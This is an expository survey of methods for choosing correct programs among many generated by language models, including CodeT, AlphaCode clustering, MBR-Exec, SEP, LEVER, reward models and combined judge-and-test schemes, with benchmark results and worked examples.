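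The asymmetry could still hold for the other half of a test, the input. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied inputs separately in *Coding Triangle*, using contest problems from the website AtCoder. Most of the complete tests that models wrote were incorrect, so they had the models write only inputs and took the outputs from official solutions. A model succeeded on a problem if its tests caught every wrong human submission that the official tests caught.

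Programs got steadily worse as the problems got harder. Test inputs got worse on medium problems, which have many unusual cases, but improved again on the hardest ones, where the difficulty lies more in finding the right method. On those, models sometimes succeeded more often with inputs than with programs. This supports the view that testing can be easier, provided that someone else supplies the expected outputs.

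Test inputs can also be hard to generate. Luo and colleagues found that models struggled to build large inputs that obeyed a problem's rules, such as a network with a path between every two points. Some problems ended up with no usable tests. The researchers concluded that writing difficult tests can be as hard as solving the problem, which is nearly the opposite of AlphaCodium's premise.

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models 324 wrong programs from recent contests and asked for an input on which each program would fail. The models did not have to state the correct output. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, found such an input for about 9% of the programs, even with a correct solution in the prompt. Its contest rating suggests it could have solved almost half of the problems from scratch.

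Sinha and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by favouring wrong programs that had passed many tests and removing those that random inputs could expose. A test writer who only has to catch common mistakes has a much easier job.

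## Choosing programs by agreement between code and tests

Generating many programs and tests and looking for agreement between them can sometimes identify a correct program, even if the model is unreliable at writing both. Correct programs all behave the same way, so they pass the same tests, while wrong programs can fail in many different ways and should agree less often. On this view, it matters less whether a model is better at writing programs or tests, as long as its mistakes differ from one another.

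CodeT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2022, turns this idea into a procedure, and researchers still compare new methods with it.

### How CodeT works

1. The model writes many programs from the task description, usually 100. Chen and colleagues first removed any example tests from the description.
2. The same model writes the tests without seeing any of the programs. Its prompt contains the description, the function's first line, a placeholder where the program would go, a comment asking for a check of the function, and the word `assert` for the model to continue from. With 100 attempts and up to five tests from each, a problem can have 500 tests.
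3. A computer runs every program on every test.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group. The group and the tests it passes make up a *consensus set*.
5. The score of a consensus set is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests.
6. CodeT submits any program from the set with the highest score.

Suppose two programs pass the same three tests. Their set scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT chooses one of the first two, although the third passes more tests.

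The plain product has a weakness. One program that passes five tests scores 5, and so do five programs that pass a single test, although the first seems more likely to be correct. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues therefore used the square root of the number of programs:

score = √(number of programs) × (number of tests)

The lone program still scores 5, but the group of five now scores only 2.2. This version did at least as well as the plain product. Both formulas are rules of thumb. A later method, B4, replaces them with a score derived from probabilities.

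CodeT's procedure follows RANSAC, a 1981 method for finding a pattern in noisy data. RANSAC picks a few data points, fits a pattern to them, counts how many other points match it, and repeats. CodeT treats a program that passes a test as a guess about what the function should do, then counts how many other programs and tests agree with that guess.

### What has to be true for agreement to work

Chen and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs are so varied that two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance.

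The variety of the mistakes can matter more than their number. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are correct. If the other 80 are spread evenly over 20 different mistakes, each wrong group has four programs, so the correct group is the largest. But if 40 programs share one mistake, they outnumber the correct ones two to one. Under the square-root score, the correct group would have to pass at least 1.4 times as many tests to score highest.

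Hiding the programs from the model when it writes tests is meant to stop the tests from favouring the programs' mistakes. This prevents direct copying, but a model that misreads the task when writing a program may misread it again when writing tests.

Four HumanEval tasks from the CodeT study illustrate the scoring. The last two columns give the correct group's score first.

| Task | Correct group | Wrong group | Plain product | With square root |
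|---|---|---|---|---|
| `below_threshold` | 61 programs, 218 tests | 30 programs, 226 tests | 13,298 to 6,780 | 1,703 to 1,238 |
| `remove_vowels` | 31 programs, 170 tests | 41 programs, 147 tests | 5,270 to 6,027 | 947 to 941 |
| `sort_array` | 3 programs, 158 tests | 4 programs, 138 tests | 474 to 552 | 274 to 276 |
| `minSubArraySum` | 7 programs, 96 tests | 16 programs, 102 tests | 672 to 1,632 | 254 to 408 |

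In `below_threshold`, the correct group passed eight fewer tests but had twice as many programs, which more than made up for it.

In `remove_vowels`, the wrong programs didn't handle capital letters. They outnumbered the correct programs but passed fewer tests. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed would have selected a wrong program. Using the square root of the number of programs instead selected a correct one, by a margin of less than 1%.

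CodeT failed on `sort_array` because the function's description was ambiguous. The function should sort a list in ascending order if the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. This was meant to be the sum of the first and last numbers, but the programs in the winning group added up the whole list. For `[1, 3, 4]`, the first and last numbers add up to 5, so the correct output is `[1, 3, 4]`. The whole list adds up to 8, so the wrong programs return `[4, 3, 1]`.

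The group of correct programs passed 20 more tests but was not chosen because it had one fewer program. With groups this small, sampling again could easily have reversed the result.

Changing the weights could not have helped with `minSubArraySum`, because the wrong group had more programs and more tests. The task is to find the smallest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list. The wrong programs started a new stretch whenever the running total fell below zero, which is the rule for finding the largest sum.

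Chen and colleagues found that misunderstandings like this were the most common cause of failure. On 53 of 164 problems, the model code-cushman-001 had written a correct program that was not in the top group. They attributed a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, overlooked unusual cases and missing import lines, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task.

### What CodeT gained, and from where

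The strongest model in the study was code-davinci-002, a version of Codex. Chen and colleagues used three familiar benchmarks and APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites. The last column shows what perfect selection would have achieved with 100 programs per problem on HumanEval and MBPP, 50 on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests.

| Benchmark | One program | CodeT | At least one correct program |
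|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% |

These scores are now dated, but the pattern is still informative. CodeT closed about 42% of the gap between one program and perfect selection on HumanEval, 23% on introductory APPS problems, and 11% on CodeContests. Agreement was least useful on the hardest problems, where correct programs were rare and the tests were poor.

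To find out whether both halves of the score were necessary, Chen and colleagues ranked the groups by each half alone on HumanEval.

| How the program was chosen | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 33.5% | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Most programs in the group | 41.2% | 44.4% | 55.9% |
| Most tests passed | 29.9% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Both (CodeT) | 44.5% | 50.2% | 65.8% |

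For the two weaker models, choosing the program that passed the most tests was worse than not selecting. But the same tests improved the results when combined with the number of programs. For the strongest model, the tests alone were more useful than the number of programs alone, presumably because that model wrote better tests.

A wrong test that no program passes is harmless because it adds nothing to any group's score. The harmful tests, which Chen and colleagues call *toxic*, are those that at least one generated program passes but the reference solution fails. In `below_threshold`, a test that expects `True` for the list `[1, 5]` and the threshold `5` is toxic because programs with the boundary mistake pass it, which raises their score. The Codex models wrote a smaller share of toxic tests than the open models InCoder and CodeGen, and also gained more from CodeT on HumanEval.

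Chen and colleagues then kept each weaker model's programs but replaced its tests with tests written by code-davinci-002. On HumanEval, InCoder's score rose from 20.6% to 26.8% and CodeGen's from 36.7% to 47.7%. On MBPP, InCoder's rose from 34.4% to 50.3%. The weaker models had written correct programs that their own tests had failed to pick out.

CodeGen's gain may have come partly from having more tests, since CodeGen produced only about 56 usable tests per HumanEval problem, while code-davinci-002 produced about 390. InCoder already produced about 390, so its gain must have come from better tests.

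A few trustworthy tests can be better for choosing programs than hundreds of generated ones. In a separate experiment on CodeContests, where the problem descriptions included an example with its correct output, CodeT solved 3.2% of the problems. Discarding the programs that failed the example and picking any of the rest solved 9.9%. Applying CodeT after that filter solved 9.6%, so the generated tests added nothing. On introductory APPS problems, adding CodeT to the filter raised the score from 43.6% to 49.6%.

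### When counting tests is enough

*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CodeT with other methods on a somewhat newer model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, with about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem. Choosing the program that passed the most tests solved 80.5% of HumanEval problems, and CodeT solved 78.1%. On MBPP, CodeT did better, solving 71.9% compared with 68.6% for counting tests. Considering the number of agreeing programs, as CodeT does, therefore does not always help.

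Both methods give every test the same weight. Sun and colleagues would rather weight each test by how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones, which they define as

δ = P(pass, if the program is correct) − P(pass, if the program is wrong)

A test that every program passes has δ = 0 and doesn't help choose between them. A toxic test can have a negative δ, because wrong programs can pass it more often than correct ones. But calculating δ directly requires knowing which programs are correct.

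ACES decides how much weight to give each test by setting that test aside and ranking the programs by all the others. If the programs that pass the test tend to rank high, it gets more weight. If they tend to rank low, it gets little or none. The better of ACES's two versions solved 84.1% of HumanEval problems and 72.4% of MBPP problems, more than CodeT or plain counting on both.

ACES still depends on the tests being right more often than misleading, because it can judge each test only against the others. On the 14 MBPP tasks with the worst tests, ACES and plain counting each solved at most one.

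### Agreement without expected outputs

When models write tests, they get the expected output wrong more often than the input. Two methods from earlier in 2022 use only the inputs. They run the programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs with each other.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, which wrote up to a million programs for each problem but could submit only ten. AlphaCode first discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of the programs, but thousands could remain.

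A separate model, trained for this purpose, then wrote new test inputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on them and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster. It submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest.

With 100,000 programs per problem, clustering raised the largest AlphaCode model's solve rate on test problems from 27.7% to 29.6%. The gain was small, partly because the example tests had already removed many wrong programs.

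The other method is MBR-Exec, which Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*. The first three letters stand for minimum Bayes risk, the principle of choosing the answer with the lowest expected error. For two programs *p* and *q*, the method defines a loss:

- loss(*p*, *q*) = 0 if they return the same output for every test input
- loss(*p*, *q*) = 1 otherwise

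MBR-Exec adds up each program's losses against all the others and chooses the program with the lowest total. If 10 of 25 programs agree with one another, each of those ten has a total loss of 15, one for each program it disagrees with, while a program that agrees with no other has 24. In effect, MBR-Exec chooses from the largest group of agreeing programs, as AlphaCode does for its first submission.

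Shi and colleagues tried this with 25 programs from a Codex model and only one test input per problem. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, accuracy rose from 50.8% for a single query to 63.6%. Discarding the queries that failed to run and choosing the most probable of the rest did even better. Much of the gain could therefore have come from running the queries at all. On MBPP, two or three inputs were clearly better than one.

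The two approaches also group programs differently. If a test expects 9 as the square of 3, a program that returns 6 and one that returns 27 both fail it, so CodeT treats them alike. Comparing outputs separates them but can't identify 9 as the right answer, which CodeT can do if enough tests expect it.

Chen and colleagues compared CodeT with their own version of AlphaCode's clustering, using the inputs from CodeT's tests. With code-davinci-002, clustering solved 55.1% of HumanEval problems and CodeT solved 65.8%. On MBPP, clustering solved 62.0% and CodeT 67.7%. Many wrong programs returned the same value for every input, such as zero or an empty string, and therefore formed a large cluster. These programs seldom pass generated tests, so CodeT gave them low scores.

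This tested clustering alone. Chen and colleagues had removed the example tests, which AlphaCode would have used to discard many of those programs, and they did not have its trained input generator. But CodeT also did better in Sun and colleagues' comparison, where MBR-Exec solved fewer problems on both HumanEval (73.0%) and MBPP (70.8%). The expected outputs evidently contained useful information even though many were wrong.

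### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Any method that runs programs on a fixed set of inputs can miss a difference between them. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, by Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), offers an alternative in which software searches for an input that makes two programs behave differently. The method, SEP, works as follows:

1. It discards programs that fail the public examples in the task description.
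2. It takes the first remaining program as the representative of a group.
3. It compares the next program with that representative by *symbolic execution*, which runs code on unknowns such as *x* in place of particular values and keeps track of the conditions that lead to each result. A solver then looks for values that would make the two results differ.
4. If the solver finds such an input, SEP compares the program with the next group's representative, or starts a new group if none is left. If the solver finds no difference within a time limit, the program joins the group.
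5. After sorting all the programs, SEP submits the representative of the largest group.

In one LiveCodeBench problem, the input is a list of up to 13 numbers between −9 and 9. Ten programs passed the public examples. The solver found that, for `[0, 0, -1]`, one of the first two programs returned 0 and the other returned 1, so SEP put them in separate groups. SEP ended with four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

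Cho and colleagues compared SEP with CodeT on HumanEval+ and 438 LiveCodeBench problems. They tested seven models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, sampling ten programs per problem. The table shows averages over the seven models and includes a version of SEP without its first step.

| Selection method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
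| SEP without public examples | 78.1% | 60.7% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| At least one correct program | 87.3% | 70.4% |

SEP leads CodeT by more than three points on both benchmarks, but Cho and colleagues do not describe giving CodeT the same filter based on public examples. Without those examples, SEP matches CodeT or falls slightly behind. Its lead therefore seems to come from a few trusted tests rather than from a better way of grouping programs. CodeT also had at most 100 tests per problem on LiveCodeBench, down from 500 on HumanEval+.

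SEP's clearest advantage is that it needs no generated tests. Its comparisons for all the LiveCodeBench problems took an average of 43 minutes per model on an ordinary processor, while writing the tests for CodeT took more than 11 hours on a specialized AI chip. Because the hardware differs, these times indicate the computing resources each method needs, but not their relative speed.

SEP is no better protected than other forms of voting against a mistake that many programs share. On LiveCodeBench, the largest group consisted mostly of wrong programs in 151 cases without the public examples, about twice as many as with the examples. Also, if the solver runs out of time before it finds a difference between a wrong program and a correct one, the wrong program joins the correct group.

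### Agreement with current models

*CoSPlay* (2026) keeps the programs that pass the most generated tests, then chooses among them by comparing their outputs on random inputs. *SPARK* (2026) uses CodeT's consensus sets and breaks ties with measures of code quality, such as how complicated the program's branches are.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's approach by using agreement with programs to remove bad tests. *BACE* (2026) improves programs and tests over many rounds and checks the programs against the public examples. If a group of programs fails these examples, the system lowers its confidence in both those programs and the tests that agree with them. Otherwise, a mistake shared by the programs and tests could gain support with each round.

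Methods based on output agreement have changed most in how they obtain inputs. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) applies clustering to problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. In its system, GenCluster, a model writes several programs that generate random inputs and several that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. GenCluster keeps an input only if at least 75% of the checkers accept it.

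Gains can still be large on harder benchmarks. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) tested GenCluster on LiveCodeBench with 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Accuracy rose from 37.7% for an average single program to 52.7%. But the test inputs came from the benchmark, so a system that had to write its own might gain less.

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) examined what matters most when models write the inputs. They compared three ways of voting on outputs, including MBR-Exec, using Google's Gemini 3 and 3.1 models. On HumanEval+, the three methods always scored within two points of each other when they used the same programs and inputs.

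The choice of inputs made a larger difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, voting on only the examples in the task description gave 86.6%, random inputs gave 89.4%, and inputs written by the model gave 95.8%. The score rose to 97.2% when the model first listed different kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then wrote several of each kind.

One common form of voting discards any program that crashes on even one generated input. It scored only 44% to 77% on HumanEval+, far below the score from submitting the first valid program, because some generated inputs broke the task's rules and made correct programs crash. The better methods treat a crash as another kind of output.

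Even good voting improved results only a little, because these models usually solve such problems on the first attempt. Jiang and colleagues' own method scored at most 1.8 points higher on HumanEval+ than submitting the first valid program, and with Gemini 3 Flash it scored slightly lower on MBPP+, the expanded version of MBPP.

In 119 cases, the method chose a wrong program although a correct one was available. These cases involved only 52 problems, many of which recurred across models and settings, so the errors were not random. In 88 of the 119, the model's single answer, written without random sampling, was correct, but voting replaced it with a more common mistake.

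## Training a separate model to judge programs

A model that judges each program separately could reject a mistake even when many programs share it, provided the model can tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Researchers train such a model, called a *trained verifier*, on programs known to be correct or incorrect. It then estimates how likely a new program is to be correct, so nobody has to generate tests when choosing between programs.

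*LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) trained verifiers about 0.5% of the size of the model that wrote the programs. The verifiers use the result of running each program as well as its code.

### How LEVER works

1. A large model, the *generator*, writes many programs for a question, and LEVER removes the duplicates.
2. A computer runs each program and records the result or the error message.
3. The verifier receives the question, the program and the result, and returns the probability that the program is correct.
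4. LEVER multiplies this by the probability that the generator gave to the program.
5. It adds up the products of all programs that returned the same result.
6. It submits a program that returned the result with the highest total.

In symbols, the score of a result *r* is

score(r) = Σ P(program) × P(correct | question, program, r)

where the sum covers every program that returned *r*. In Ni and colleagues' illustration, the question is how many students in a class are between 20 and 30 years old, and the programs are database queries.

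| What the query does | Result | Generator's probability | Verifier's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the students' names | John, … | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Counts the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Counts the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Uses a column that doesn't exist | Error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The two counting queries both return 5, so their products add up to about 0.35, and LEVER submits one of them. The generator alone would have chosen the query that returns a list of names. The verifier can learn to detect that a list of names doesn't answer a "how many" question, even without access to the correct number of students.

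The last step resembles the voting in MBR-Exec, which also groups programs by their output. But here each program's vote is weighted by its scores from the verifier and the generator, so a small group with high scores can beat a larger one.

To train the verifier, Ni and colleagues needed programs labelled as correct or incorrect. They took questions with known answers, had the generator write 20 to 100 programs for each, and ran them. A program counted as correct if its result matched the known answer. For tasks with several test cases, it had to match on all of them. They also added correct programs written by people where the data included them.

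This labelling is easy but imperfect. If five students in the class happen to be older than 22, a query that counts those students also returns 5 and gets the label "correct". Such accidental matches don't seem to have done much harm. Leaving out the human-written programs lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points, so training with known answers alone works nearly as well.

### What LEVER gained

The main generator was code-davinci-002, the Codex model that also gave CodeT its best results. The table compares LEVER with two simpler methods. *Greedy decoding* generates one program by taking the most likely continuation at each step. *Error pruning* runs the generated programs, discards those that crash, and selects the most probable one left.

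| Benchmark | Task | Greedy decoding | Error pruning | LEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Database queries | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| WikiTableQuestions | Questions about tables | 53.0% | 54.9% | 65.8% |
| GSM8k | School maths problems | 67.2% | 72.6% | 84.5% |
| MBPP | Short Python tasks | 62.0% | 60.2% | 68.9% |

LEVER beat error pruning by 4.6 to 11.9 points, so it did more than avoid crashes. The scores themselves are long out of date.

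MBPP is the only one of the four benchmarks that tests ordinary programming. In the others, each question has a single answer, and the program is just a way to compute it. A GSM8k program is correct if it produces the right number, whereas an MBPP function has to work on several inputs. The gain on MBPP was 6.9 points over greedy decoding. CodeT had gained 9.6 points there with the same generator, but from a lower baseline and with a different prompt, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

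LEVER also needs data to run the program on. For database questions, that is the database. For MBPP, Ni and colleagues used the inputs from the benchmark's own tests, and gave the verifier the program's outputs but not the expected outputs. A user with only a task description would have to find inputs elsewhere, though inputs are easier to produce than expected outputs.

The verifier needs little training data. With 250 training questions, LEVER improved on the baseline by 1.7 to 10 points for every benchmark and generator that Ni and colleagues tested at that size. The source of the training programs matters more. On GSM8k, a verifier trained on Codex's programs raised Codex's development-set accuracy from 72.1% to 83.7%, while one trained on programs by InCoder, a weaker model, lowered it to 70.0%. Only about 2% of InCoder's programs were correct, so that verifier had few correct examples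 to learn from. On Spider, however, verifiers trained on one generator's programs helped with every other generator.

### What running the program adds

To find out how much the verifier relied on the results, Ni and colleagues trained it without them. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks:

- by 6.6 points on WikiTableQuestions
- by 5.6 points on MBPP
- by 3.0 points on Spider
- by 1.2 points on GSM8k

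The programs for WikiTableQuestions and MBPP crashed more often, which probably explains the larger losses there. Execution results also helped LEVER catch subtler errors. When it replaced a wrong program with a correct one, the wrong program had often returned a value of the wrong type or in an implausible range.

The same clues don't help when two results look alike. One question in WikiTableQuestions asks which county comes first when counties are ranked by median family income. A correct query sorts from highest to lowest and returns Sanders, but LEVER chose a query that sorts from lowest to highest and returns Jefferson, which is also a county name. Cases like this were the second most common reason for failure, after cases where the generator had written no correct program.

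Ni and colleagues found the same limit when they ranked all the programs by the verifier's score and checked how many were correct at each level. The verifier was better than the generator at ranking obvious mistakes low. Near the top, where programs and results were similar, its ranking was poor on three of the four benchmarks, and the generator's probabilities were usually more reliable. Multiplying the verifier's score by the generator's probability gave the best ranking on all four.

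LEVER shows that the result of running a program is evidence of whether the program is correct, even when nobody knows the right result, and that a small model can learn to use this evidence. LEVER generates no tests, so it doesn't measure whether models are better at writing programs or tests.

Ni and colleagues also tested more directly how well a model can check its own work, by using the generator as the judge, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training. It did worse than error pruning. They mention this in a footnote without figures, and the models are old. Still, the generator could write many of the programs but was apparently bad at recognizing which were right, while a model a tiny fraction of its size could learn to do so from labelled examples.

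### Judges that only read the code

Many later judges do not run the program at all. They are usually *reward models*, which give each program a score instead of a probability. Training uses pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect. If the correct program scores *a* and the incorrect one *b*, the model's estimate that the first is the better one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

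Training pushes this number towards 1. With scores of 3 and 1, for example, it is about 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same number, because only the difference counts. Such a model can therefore pick the program that looks best out of ten even if its scores don't show whether any of them is correct. For this reason, *SWE-RM* (2025), which concerns judges for software engineering, argues that a judge should be evaluated on how accurately it classifies programs and how well calibrated its scores are, as well as on whether it picks the best candidate.

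Reward models are weakest on wrong programs that look right. Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2025), in *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking*, tried to correct this with a system called RewardRanker. They trained a reward model on two million pairs from programming contests and then used it to train a generator. They tested the trained generator's programs and added the wrong ones that the reward model had ranked highly to the training data for another round.

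On MBPP, RewardRanker solved 69.9% of the tasks. A version of LEVER that Sorokin and colleagues rebuilt with models of the same size solved 69.4%, and the generator alone solved 65.4%. RewardRanker and LEVER are effectively tied, since half a point on MBPP is five tasks at most. But RewardRanker chooses among programs without running them, so it can be used when there are no inputs to run them on.

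The extra training round gave mixed results. On a benchmark of eight programming languages, RewardRanker averaged 69.9% after one round. It averaged 69.7% after a second round with the highly ranked wrong programs, while a version that Sorokin and colleagues describe as refined with self-generated examples reached 70.9%. The original generator had scored 66.1%, but part of the improvement may come from the generator's further training rather than from better selection among its programs.

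Training a reward model still requires good tests to label the training programs. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) labelled theirs with the verified tests of 24,000 contest problems, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. When they also counted programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as correct, the reward model became slightly worse at choosing programs.

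They also trained a second reward model on a collection of problems whose tests were machine-generated. They used each reward model in place of tests to train the same code model, which solved 15.95% of CodeForces problems after training with the first reward model and 11.58% after training with the second. The two collections also contain different problems, so unreliable tests may not explain the whole gap.

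### Trained judges against generated tests

So far, none of these comparisons puts a trained judge and generated tests to work on the same programs. Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, built a set of benchmarks for doing that. They made them out of existing ones as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes many programs for each problem. Some prompts ask for a correct program and others for a "somewhat incorrect" one, with suggestions such as ignoring the last element of a list.
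2. A computer runs every program on the benchmark's trusted tests and records the share it passes.
3. The researchers keep about five programs per problem, including a correct one, with pass rates spread as evenly as possible from top to bottom.
4. Each method under study ranks the programs, and the researchers compare its ranking with the true one.

The most demanding versions are HE-R+, made from HumanEval+ with an average of 764 trusted tests per problem, and MBPP-R+, made from MBPP+ with about 109.

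Each language model wrote ten tests from the problem description, and each program's score was the share of these tests it passed. Reward models scored the programs directly. The table shows how often each method put the best program first and the worst program last. If several programs tied for first place, the method got only partial credit. A random ranking of five programs would get 20% in every column.

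| Method | Best first, HE-R+ | Best first, MBPP-R+ | Worst last, HE-R+ | Worst last, MBPP-R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ten generated tests* | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 48.5% | 60.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71.2% | 60.1% | 73.8% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 79.1% | 68.5% | 80.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 70.8% | 76.4% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| o3-mini | 88.2% | 79.9% | 84.0% | 80.1% |
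| *Reward models* | | | | |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 68.3% | 70.9% | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| AceCodeRM 32B | 77.4% | 74.9% | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | 76.2% | 75.1% | 59.2% | 46.0% |

Only the "best first" columns matter for choosing a program, and there, whether reward models or generated tests do better depends on which model wrote the tests. On MBPP-R+, the 7B reward model beat tests from the similarly sized Qwen2.5-Coder by almost 11 points, and the 32B reward model beat its counterpart's tests by more than six. On HE-R+, generated tests were slightly ahead at both sizes. Tests from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini beat every reward model on both benchmarks.

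Reward models were much worse at finding the worst program. Ficek and colleagues suggest that ranking wrong programs is partly subjective. A program with one misplaced character can fail every test even though almost all of its code is right, and a reward model that reads the code may reasonably rank it above a cruder program that passes a few tests.

Generated tests can also improve when a model writes more of them. With 25 tests instead of 10, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 83.8% to 91.6% on HE-R+ and from 77.5% to 80.3% on MBPP-R+. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gained less than three points on HE-R+ and four on MBPP-R+.

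This is the fairest comparison of the two approaches, but its programs are unusual. GPT-4o wrote some of them to be wrong on purpose. Their pass rates are also spread evenly, so most wrong programs fail a good share of the tests. Ten tests catch such programs more easily than they would catch one that fails only in a rare case. The reward models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are better.

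Zhu and colleagues compared their reward model with tests from a stronger source, the model that Wang and colleagues had trained to write both programs and tests. That model wrote eight programs and eight tests for each problem on four benchmarks. Choosing programs with the reward model worked about as well as choosing them with the tests, and took 0.31 seconds per problem on average, compared with 3.20 seconds for the tests. Writing the tests took about two thirds of that time, and running them took the rest.

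Two older reward models had done worse than the tests. On LiveCodeBench, for instance, choosing programs with the tests solved 43.6% of the problems, while choosing with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, solved 37.7%. The newer judge closed most or all of the gap between reward models and tests. Zhu and colleagues also report that it scored the correct program higher in 87.9% of pairs, but the problems came from the same collection as its training data, so the figure may be too high for new problems.

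Training a judge may be harder for code than for other subjects. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a small reasoning model to read several candidate answers and pick the best. The training helped in both maths and programming, but the gains were larger and more reliable in maths.

### Mistakes that are easy to overlook

A judge that reads the code may still choose a wrong program when the error is small. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) examined the wrong programs that their reward models had ranked near the top. Many were sensible apart from a small mistake. A common one in Python was using `/`, which keeps the fraction, where the task needed `//`.

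The earlier task of turning seconds into whole minutes shows the difficulty. The correct `seconds // 60` and the incorrect `seconds / 60` look almost the same to a model trained on program text. Running them on 3901 seconds distinguishes them, because the first returns 65 and the second returns about 65.02. On contest problems, programs with this kind of error made up 2.9% of all candidates and 3.4% of the reward model's top 16, so the model had not learned to rank them lower.

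The remedy was to run a few tests first and use the reward model to rank only the programs that passed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model wrote 128 programs per problem, and Orlanski and colleagues measured how often each method would choose a correct program from a set of 64.

| How the program was chosen | CodeContests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent program text | 2.6% | 84.2% |
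| Reward model | 6.3% | 81.4% |
| One test, then most frequent | 15.7% | 87.6% |
| One test, then reward model | 16.9% | 86.0% |
| Ten tests, then most frequent | 17.1% | 92.5% |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.1% | 90.1% |
| All tests | 20.7% | 96.0% |

On CodeContests, a single test helped far more than the reward model. On HumanEval, the reward model did worse than picking the most frequent program, with or without tests. Its training data came from contests and school maths, so HumanEval's problems were unfamiliar. The tests came from the benchmarks and were always correct, whereas a model's own tests would have rejected some correct programs.

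The reward model's advantage is that it processed programs 8.6 times as fast as the full set of tests. This speed matters most for large software projects, where each test run may require setting up a whole system. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off for such projects: judges that don't run the code use few resources, but can be less reliable and may judge code by its style instead of what it does.

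### Using a judge and tests together

If tests miss behavior they don't exercise and judges miss small mistakes, combining them should work better than using either alone. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried combining them for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*. Models were trained on much less Verilog than Python and write poor tests for it.

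They trained a judge with 4 billion parameters on about 47,000 written judgements by larger models, keeping only those whose verdict agreed with trusted tests. The same small model also wrote five tests per problem, with similar examples in its prompt. Their method, EAHC, groups programs by the tests they pass, as CodeT does, but scores each group differently:

score = 0.6 × (share of tests passed) + 0.4 × (highest judge score in the group)

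It then submits the judge's top-rated program from the winning group. The table gives averages over nine generators, including GPT-5, with ten programs per problem.

| How the program was chosen | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| CodeT, generator's own tests | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| CodeT, tests by GPT-5 | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| EAHC's tests alone | 58.0% | 62.5% |
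| Trained judge alone | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Judge shown the test results | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| Judge and tests scored separately (EAHC) | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| At least one correct program | 71.3% | 77.8% |

The trained judge did better than its own model's tests on both benchmarks, though only narrowly on ResBench, and combining the judge with the tests did better than either alone. EAHC did not always help. On VerilogEval-v2, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 85.9% with a single program to 84.0%.

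Giving the judge the test results worked worse than keeping the two scores separate, for every generator on both benchmarks. LEVER's verifier, by contrast, did better with results than without, but it received each program's actual output and had been trained on thousands of examples to interpret it. Yang and colleagues' judge received passes and failures from unreliable tests and had not been trained to interpret them.

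The tests on VerilogEval-v2 failed 47% of the correct programs. Yang and colleagues found that the judge tended to follow the test results anyway, rejecting programs that failed and approving those that passed. A judge trained to distrust bad tests might do better, but the researchers did not train one.

Their judge was also inconsistent. When two programs both passed every trusted test, it gave them opposite verdicts in 4.8% of cases on VerilogEval-v2 and 7.1% on ResBench. It sometimes gave different scores to identical code. Grouping programs by their test results reduces the effect of this inconsistency, because the whole group gets one score.

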